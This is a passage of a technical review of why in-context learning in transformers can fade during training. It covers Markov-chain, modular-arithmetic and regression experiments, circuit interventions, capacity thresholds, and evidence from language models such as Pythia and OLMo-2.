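Models trained on few chains ended up recognising them, and those trained on the most chains ended up counting transitions. Transience occurred in between, mostly with 32 to 1,024 chains. With 64 chains, for example, the model first counted states, then abruptly began counting transitions around step 600. After about step 1,000, it slowly switched to recognising chains. Its predictions for the training chains kept improving, while those for new chains got worse.

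As in linear regression, extra width favoured memorising. When Park and colleagues made the model four times as wide, it needed 1,024 chains to learn to count transitions, 16 times as many as before. They gave the wider model fewer training steps so that both used about the same amount of computation. When every model trained for 10,000 steps, wider models instead seemed to do better on new chains, which the researchers attributed to wider models learning more per step.

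The choice of position embeddings also mattered. The small image-labelling model developed ICL only with learned embeddings. On Markov chains, however, transition counting formed early with rotary embeddings and much later with learned ones.

### What changes inside the model

Park and colleagues looked for matching changes inside a model with one attention head per layer, trained on 64 chains. At step 855, when the model was counting transitions, it had the attention patterns of an induction circuit. By step 110,133, when it was recognising chains, layer 1 attended partly to the current state as well as the previous one, and layer 2 spread its attention almost evenly over the sequence.

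In the image-labelling transformer, layer 1 also began to attend to the current token as ICL faded, but layer 2's function stayed much the same. The changes involved in transience can therefore differ between tasks.

The researchers also compared the outputs of neurons in the last MLP layer with the chains' transition probabilities. With four training chains, the average mismatch was 0.09 for those chains and 0.17 for chains outside the training set. With 64 training chains, which is in the range where ICL fades, the figures were 0.11 and 0.13. This smaller gap is weaker evidence that the model stored its training chains.

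These results show that the model's internals and behaviour changed together, but not that one change caused the other. Park and colleagues noted that confirming a causal link would require interventions on the model. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) carried out such interventions on a similar two-layer transformer, with sequences of 256 states, in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*.

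They took the connections between the model's attention and MLP layers one at a time, replaced each connection's signal with its average over many sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections that mattered formed a different circuit for each of the four methods. With minor alterations, networks restricted to these circuits kept much of their performance.

The circuit for counting transitions was again an induction circuit. The one for recognising a chain from its transitions works in three steps:

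1. Layer 1's attention and MLP turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector.
2. Layer 2's attention averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The result, called a task vector, identifies the chain.
3. Layer 2's MLP combines the task vector with the current state to produce the stored probabilities for the next one.

To test this, Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the model was processing a sequence from another. The model then predicted according to the first chain, which shows that the task vector controls which stored probabilities the model uses.

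The researchers also tracked attention throughout training. In runs where the general method faded, layer 2 stopped matching states and began averaging over the sequence. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that one circuit replaces another, not just that the model's predictions change.

The second MLP's role also fits regression experiments by Bernstein and colleagues, who partly restored the general method by removing memorised details from the second block's MLP.

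### The first threshold: which circuit forms first

When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the model of Gibson and colleagues went from counting states to recognising chains and never learned to count transitions. With more chains, it learned to count transitions first. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random starting point. Of 64 runs with 94 chains, some formed the induction circuit early, and others still hadn't formed it after 50,000 steps.

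The researchers explain this as a race like the one Nguyen and Reddy had proposed for a simpler task. Extra chains slow down memorising but not the induction circuit. They tested this in two ways:

- They slowed the induction circuit by changing the gradients that train layer 1 to attend to the previous state. The threshold roughly doubled.
- They sped up memorising by telling the second MLP which chain had produced each sequence. The threshold rose about tenfold.

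The first test changed neither the data nor what the network could represent, so a shortage of capacity can't explain the shift.

Gibson and colleagues also explained why the induction circuit starts to form. Training plateaus while the model predicts by counting states, because most changes to the weights hardly help, but two weak cues in random chains push the model towards the circuit. One is that a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. In these ten-state chains, the average probability is about 10.8% instead of 10%, which is enough to push layer 1 towards attending to the previous state. The other cue trains layer 2 to match states.

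When the researchers removed the first cue from the data, attention to the previous state grew more slowly at first, as they predicted. The circuit can therefore form without help from a rival strategy. But in the image-labelling model, ICL got stuck on a plateau when it was the only strategy that worked.

The theory also predicts that the circuit takes longer to form with longer sequences. If the model predicts only the last state of each sequence, the formation time should grow in proportion to N / ln N, where N is the sequence length. Going from 256 to 1,024 states would make the circuit take about 3.2 times as long to form. The predicted scaling held for models trained with a simple form of gradient descent, but the theory leaves out the effects of more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings.

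### The second threshold: how many chains the model can store

Above the first threshold, the general method appears but may not last. Recognising chains gives a lower training loss, so a model that can store enough of them eventually switches to that method. Gibson and colleagues estimated that the switch stops being possible at about 7,000 chains.

They based the estimate on how long the general method lasted. They measured the time from its appearance until the training loss fell below the lowest value that counting transitions could reach, which is possible only with some memorising. Apart from an added linear term, this time grew roughly in proportion to

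1 / (7,000 − K)²,

where K is the number of chains. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 chains makes this part four times as long, and going to 5,500 makes it 16 times as long. A separate estimate, from the share of chains the model memorised, suggested that memorising would stop at about 5,000 chains.

Both figures are extrapolations. The training loss was still falling slowly at high diversity, so no run can show that a model would never memorise.

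A storage limit is plausible for this network, though. Each ten-state chain has 90 independent transition probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000, while the network has about 90,000 weights. It could still store rough versions of the chains, but with enough chains these would no longer predict better than counting transitions in the context.

To find the bottleneck, the researchers built a smaller model with only the parts needed for recognition. Its limit rose roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, until the vector was about long enough to hold a full set of transition probabilities. Removing one hidden layer from the second MLP cut the limit to a tenth, but adding one to the first MLP made little difference. The bottleneck seems to be turning a task vector into the right probabilities, not working out which chain produced the sequence.

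With enough chains and a long enough task vector, this smaller model also learned to predict new chains, even though it couldn't form an induction circuit. So the same type of circuit can support either memorisation or a general method, depending on what training stores in the task vector.

The two thresholds help to reconcile the timing and capacity explanations. Whether the general method appears before memorising takes over depends on timing, while whether memorising can eventually replace it depends on capacity. The evidence for the first threshold is stronger, because the researchers moved it by changing the speed of each circuit. The capacity explanation is also harder to apply to linear regression, where Carroll and colleagues' models kept the general method even though they had only a few hundred rules to store.

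### Predicting the switch without looking inside

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* tested whether a formula could predict these transitions from behaviour alone. It treats a transformer's prediction as a weighted average of the ideal memorising predictor and the ideal general one. Memorising has more weight than the general method when

γ × N^(1−α) × (loss gap) > (complexity gap).

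N is the amount of training, and the loss gap is how much better memorising does on the training tasks. This is a version of the trade-off between loss and complexity from the regression work, but here complexity can be measured. To measure it, the researchers compressed the code and data for each predictor with several file compressors and took the smallest result. A third constant, β, controls how much complexity counts.

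They tried this on linear regression, a classification task like Nguyen and Reddy's, and a simpler relative of the Markov task. In this simpler task, the model sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next one, so it only has to count types. For each setting, they fitted α, β and γ to predictions from 11 training runs, then tested the formula on other amounts of training and numbers of tasks.

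Across 72 combinations of model and task settings, the fit was very close:

| Task | Match with the transformer's predictions | Correlation between predicted and measured reliance on memorising |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | 92% agreement | 0.98 |
| Balls and urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The formula also predicts that the time before the general method fades grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, partly because evidence for memorising builds up more and more slowly. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity gap would quadruple the time. The urn experiments showed this faster growth, although the last two switches came later than predicted.

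These results don't show what changes inside a transformer. The formula's constants have to be fitted again for each setting, so it can't predict when a new kind of model will lose ICL until someone has trained some models of that kind. The researchers fitted and tested the formula on sequences from training tasks, and they haven't yet extended it to new tasks or to the four methods in the Markov experiments.

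The formula, like the regression trade-off, implies that memorising should eventually win with any finite number of tasks, though perhaps after an impractically long time. But if the second threshold is a strict capacity limit, the general method would last forever on very diverse data. The experiments so far can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Modular arithmetic

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, found transience in a task with exact answers. Each training sequence contained up to 32 examples of a rule

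z = ax + by (mod 29),

where "mod 29" means taking the remainder after division by 29. The model saw x, y and z but not a and b, which define the task. There are 841 possible tasks, and the researchers kept some of them out of training to test whether the model could learn a new rule from context.

A six-layer model trained on 256 tasks learned to solve new ones and then lost this ability within the 200,000-step run. The ability lasted when the model was trained on enough additional tasks. Four-layer models could lose it too, but training on more tasks or more of the possible (x, y) pairs prevented this. Two-layer models needed more than 256 tasks to solve new ones. He et al. reported no transience in these models and suggested that they had too little capacity to memorise well.

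The general ability faded even though these runs used weight decay. The models struggled to learn unless the researchers chose the training tasks in groups of four and balanced every batch, so the exact numbers may not apply to less carefully arranged data.

Models that could solve new tasks showed signs of two methods. Suppose a = 2 and b = 3, and the context contains x = 2, y = 3, z = 13. For the query x = 4, y = 6, a model can double the example to get 26. This works only when the query is a multiple of an example. The other method combines examples. If the context also contains x = 1, y = 0, z = 2, the model can answer x = 5, y = 6 by doubling the first example and adding the second, which gives 28. The two-layer model mostly relied on scaling single examples, while the four-layer model learned to combine examples when the context contained enough of them.

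In the two-layer models that could solve new tasks, some attention heads arranged numbers in circles, which is useful for arithmetic with remainders. These patterns were less regular in models trained on fewer tasks, but that comparison is between different models and doesn't show how a single model changes as it declines. He and colleagues inferred from the accuracy and loss curves that memorising circuits had overtaken general ones, so the evidence of transience in modular arithmetic is still only behavioural.

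## Evidence from language models

Models trained on text can't answer everything from memory, because documents keep introducing new names and facts. As of late 2026, none of the studies discussed below reports a general loss of in-context learning (ICL) during training on text. Some models lost one form of ICL but kept others. In other models, attention heads changed what they did as one mechanism replaced another, while ICL kept improving.

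Most of this evidence comes from checkpoints that developers have published. Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, has checkpoints covering 143,000 training steps, or about 300 billion tokens. OLMo-2, from the research institute Ai2, has checkpoints covering several trillion tokens.

### Tokens the model has never seen

In-context learning declines most clearly on unfamiliar tokens. Some tokens are so rare in the training data that a language model barely learns their embeddings, the vectors that represent them. A model asked to repeat such a token can give a bizarre answer, even though repeating it doesn't require knowing what it means.

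Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, defined structural ICL as the ability to do a task from context regardless of what the embeddings of one or more tokens contain. They tested it by replacing those embeddings with random vectors. They used the term conditional ICL for the ordinary kind, which only needs to work with trained embeddings.

One study began with the MultiBERTs, repeated training runs of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. At each checkpoint, the researchers trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell nouns from adjectives from the model's internal vectors. They then tested the probe on sentences like "The dog is happy", with random vectors in place of "dog" and "happy". Each word's position still indicates its class. Averaged over three runs, the probe's accuracy in layer 7 rose early in training and then fell to chance.

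The model also came to rely less on context for words it knew. At first, a probe could identify word classes better from layer 7 than from the embeddings alone, but this advantage almost disappeared, sooner for common words than for rare ones. In sentences like "The happy is dog", the probe's answers increasingly matched each word's usual class instead of the class its position suggested.

This resembles the shift from context to memory in the image-labelling models, but the sentences contained no worked examples, so they tested a broader use of context than ICL. The shift also does little harm to the model's performance on real text, where a word's usual class is nearly always right. Because the researchers trained the probe on known words, it may have learned to rely on stored information that random vectors lack, and so missed other information about position that remained in the model.

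The test on Pythia-1.4B avoids this problem because it uses the model's own predictions. The model had to complete the syllogism "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are …", and the score compared the probability of Z with that of Y. When X, Y and Z were letters of the alphabet, accuracy rose to almost 100% over training. When X was an unseen token, accuracy rose early and then fell below chance.

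A score below chance means the model favoured Y. It would make this mistake if it copied what followed "X are" in the first premise, as an induction head does, but Anand and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, Pythia lost the ability to handle an unfamiliar term while it got better at the same task with familiar ones.

### Why the ability fades

To study why in-context learning is transient, Anand and colleagues trained a six-layer BERT-style model on an artificial language with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Each sequence contained a noun, an adjective and "is", followed by either the noun or the adjective as a query. The model had to copy the words in an order that depended on whether the query was a noun or an adjective. For "dog is happy" and the query "dog", the answer was "happy dog dog". The model could infer the query's class from the word order or memorise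 it, but memorising was unreliable for the 10% of words that could belong to either class.

Structural ICL appeared early and then vanished, whether word frequencies were equal or skewed. Conditional ICL survived in most of these settings. With a very skewed distribution (a Zipf exponent of 1.5), the model memorised the common words and failed on the rarest. Its overall accuracy remained high because those words hardly ever came up.

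The researchers traced the loss to the embeddings. During training, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives formed two clusters, far from the model's initial random vectors. Structural ICL disappeared at about the time a probe could first tell the clusters apart. From then on, the other layers could get each word's class from its embedding, so training did little to preserve a procedure that worked without this information. Random vectors had also become unlike the layers' usual input.

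Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 did little or nothing to prevent this loss, whereas a moderate weight penalty had preserved ICL in the 2023 image-labelling models. The two results are compatible because the 2023 study didn't test untrained embeddings.

### Keeping the ability by resetting embeddings

If structural ICL fades because the embeddings become informative, it should last when they can't. Anand and colleagues tested this with active forgetting, a method from research on adapting language models to new languages:

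1. Train the model normally for a fixed number of steps, 1,000 in the main experiments.
2. Replace all the embeddings with new random vectors, but keep the model's other weights.
3. Resume training until the next reset, and repeat the cycle.

Each reset of the embeddings erases the word classes stored in them, so the model has to use word order until it learns the new embeddings. After enough resets, the other layers learn a procedure that works with any embeddings. The models reached almost perfect accuracy on random vectors they had never seen. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the timing alone, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the ability lasted.

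But the resets prevent the model from keeping information in its embeddings, so it loses in-weights learning (IWL). Temporary forgetting avoids this by stopping the resets partway through training. By then, the other layers can work from context, and the embeddings of common words can store word classes, so the model ends up using memory for those words. Rare words appear too seldom for their embeddings to change much, so the model continues to use context for them, as it does for unseen words.

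Continuing the resets for longer makes the model rely more on context, while stopping them very early only sometimes preserves structural ICL. The method also worked in a small GPT-2-style model on a version of the image-labelling task that used tokens instead of drawings. With resets every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000 steps, the model kept structural ICL and roughly 90% of its IWL on common tokens.

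These methods apply from the start of training. For models that are already trained, the researchers devised probabilistic temporary forgetting. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, and at each step they gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings. After each step, they restored the original embeddings, which preserved the model's knowledge about words.

Accuracy rose from 2% to 92.7% on syllogisms with an unseen term and barely changed, from 93.3% to 92.3%, on those with familiar terms. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text left accuracy on unseen terms far below chance, so the gain came from the random embeddings. But the test covered only one kind of syllogism with one unseen term, and Anand and colleagues called it a proof of concept. They didn't try any of the methods in the full training of a large language model.

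### Heads that change jobs while ICL improves

In the two-layer image-labelling model, in-context learning faded when attention heads in layer 1 changed what they attended to. Heads in language models also change, but in-context learning improves when they do.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector (FV) heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital, which the model builds from the examples in its prompt. To find FV heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then inserted this average while the model processed prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much it raised the probability of the correct answer.

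Researchers used ablation to find out which attention heads mattered, replacing each ablated head's output with its average over many tasks. Removing function vector (FV) heads lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt much more than removing induction heads did. Some heads do both jobs, so the researchers also removed induction heads while sparing the strongest FV heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

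The evidence on training is weaker because it comes from observing the heads without intervening on them. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function vector (FV) heads around step 16,000. Many FV heads first behaved like induction heads, then did so less as they became better at representing tasks. No FV heads turned into induction heads. In-context learning accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually throughout training.

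Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction heads are an early version of FV heads and help models learn them. The ablations can't confirm this because they show only what the finished model needs, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with a billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, but left out of the loss every token that it could have predicted by finding the same pair of tokens earlier in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens and removed much of the training signal for induction heads. By step 5,000, the model could continue a repeated random sequence only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, scored 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't explain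 the difference.

The model still learned tasks whose answers it couldn't simply copy, such as giving Cairo for Egypt after seeing other countries and their capitals. Its average accuracy across 34 tasks was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples contained the right answer, it was more accurate than the ordinary model, at 22.1% compared with 15.1%. It also developed FV heads. A model can therefore develop this kind of ICL without first forming a strong set of induction heads. But this model did form some weaker induction heads, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a few of them help.

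This model's accuracy on repeated passages of natural text also rose early and later fell, which could be mistaken for transience. Şahin and colleagues found that the model initially predicted the same passages equally well without the repetition, so the early rise came from better knowledge of language, not from copying that it later lost.

### Recognising a task and learning one

A language model can do well on a prompt without learning anything new from the examples. If the prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", the model may recognise the task and apply what it learned in training. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls this task recognition and distinguishes it from task learning, in which the model learns new links between inputs and labels from the examples. Task recognition relies on stored knowledge, somewhat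 like in-weights learning (IWL), but it also uses the context to select which knowledge to apply.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed both abilities through the training of models including Pythia, OLMo-7B, Amber-7B and MiniCPM-2B. They used 16 classification datasets and three versions of each prompt:

| Labels in the examples | What the prompt tests |
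|---|---|
| Correct | Ordinary ICL, which can use both abilities |
| Chosen at random from the real labels | Task recognition |
| Replaced consistently with unrelated symbols | Task learning |

The researchers compared successive checkpoints and counted the two abilities as competing whenever one improved and the other declined, each by more than a percentage point. This happened in every model, and in some more than half of the time. Models with more intense competition tended to end up with worse ICL (correlation −0.59).

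All of this evidence is correlational, and the count doesn't establish competition, because two accuracies that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. For Pythia-6.9B, the share of intervals with competition was 12.5% with eight intermediate checkpoints, 37.5% with 16 and 53.1% with 32, so the result depends heavily on the number of checkpoints. Accuracy with correct labels also tended to rise while the abilities were supposedly competing.

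These fluctuations, whatever their cause, didn't amount to a loss of ICL. Wang and colleagues reported that ordinary ICL was best at the end of training, although task recognition and task learning usually weren't both at their best then.

They also combined the predictions of two Pythia-1B checkpoints, choosing the best one for each ability. The pair reached 56.3% accuracy, compared with 44.6% for the final model alone. Combining two randomly chosen checkpoints gave 52.7%, so most of the gain came from combining predictions rather than from recovering an ability the final model had lost.

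### Abilities that are still growing after trillions of tokens

Longer training runs give a better chance of seeing a slow decline. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed 17 long runs with a task based on invented word endings. For example, a prompt might show that "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak, and give "zud-or-um" as the form for "big one zud". The right form for "big many wug" is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the ending from the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Every prompt uses new endings, so memorizing endings during training doesn't help.

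At each checkpoint, the researchers blocked attention from the answer to parts of the prompt. Because this is an intervention rather than a comparison of accuracies, it shows what the answer depends on at that stage. In OLMo-2-7B, the ending in the closest example at first mattered more than the word "many" in the question, but this reversed between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of training.

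The model began to choose the right form more often than chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it learned to write the form without a list of options even later. By 3.9 trillion tokens, it ranked the right form first in 53% of prompts and wrote it in 17%. Further training on other data and averaging several versions of the model raised these figures to 69% and 30%. This form of ICL was still improving at the end of training, long after copying had become less influential.

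The pattern was less smooth in some runs. In OLMo-2-13B, the copied ending regained its influence for a while before losing it again. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the closest example later recovered more than 80% of its peak influence, but the finished model still ranked the right form first in 85% of prompts. Ten of the 17 runs never did better than chance, so in those runs the ability failed to appear rather than faded.

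Simple copying also lasted. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* tested 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models at several points in training, up to about 4 trillion tokens. At every checkpoint, both models could copy a label that recurred in the prompt, and removing 16 heads that detect repeated tokens eliminated their preference for that label from the first checkpoint on. Pythia-1.4B was at chance throughout, so its results can't show whether the ability lasts. Kapl and colleagues tracked individual heads in 3-billion-parameter models that gained layers during training. Most of the strongest induction heads at the end of training had developed from copies of early ones. Kapl and colleagues, too, found that FV heads emerged later.

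### Why text might preserve ICL

The most convincing explanation is that varied text keeps ICL useful. Unlike the training data for the image-labelling models, text constantly includes people, places and variable names that a model can't have memorised. The formula from Musat and colleagues therefore implies that some training signal for ICL should always remain. The MultiBERTs results fit this explanation, since the use of context faded for word classes, which a model can memorise almost completely.

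Skewed word frequencies probably help ICL last in some cases, but they don't guarantee it. A moderate skew delayed the decline in the 2023 image-labelling models, and the MultiBERTs relied on context for longer with rare words than with common ones. But with the strongest skew that Anand and colleagues tested, their model could not handle the rarest words at all. Whether ICL lasts depends on whether training still includes enough rare or new words for the model to maintain a method for handling them.

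There is less evidence that weight decay preserves ICL. It didn't preserve structural ICL in the artificial language, and none of these studies varied only weight decay in models trained on text to see how long ICL lasted.

Training may also have been too short to show a decline, because text contains far more associations than the 1,600 labels in the 2023 runs, and most of them are rare. Individual words do recur often. A word that makes up one in a million tokens appears about 3.9 million times in 3.9 trillion tokens, more often than each class served as the query in those runs. The underfitting account in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* implies that models eventually memorise any finite set of tasks, but even if so, doing this for text could take far longer than any existing run. Real documents also may not behave like a fixed set of tasks.

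The tests could also be missing a decline. A common measure of ICL is the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing FV heads did, while removing FV heads had the larger effect on accuracy in tasks with examples. In the model trained by Şahin and colleagues, the loss-based measure got worse during training while the model was learning new tasks from examples, so this measure alone would have wrongly indicated a loss of ICL.

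Ordinary prompts make the opposite mistake more likely, because their correct labels let a model succeed by recognising the task. Invented words test whether a model can still use its context when it has no stored answer, but they leave out familiar items, where the synthetic results suggest ICL should fade first. The fine-tuned Gemini Nano model, for example, sometimes gave an address it had memorised when the prompt stated another.

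A closer equivalent of the flipped-label test would give familiar words new meanings in the prompt and track the model's answers through a long training run. Wang and colleagues used unrelated symbols, which come close but don't directly contradict what the model has stored. Yang and colleagues created that conflict by swapping the real labels when they compared fine-tuned models. Running the same test on every published checkpoint of a model such as OLMo-2 would show whether the model becomes less likely to follow its context on facts it has learned well, even as its general ability to learn from examples improves.
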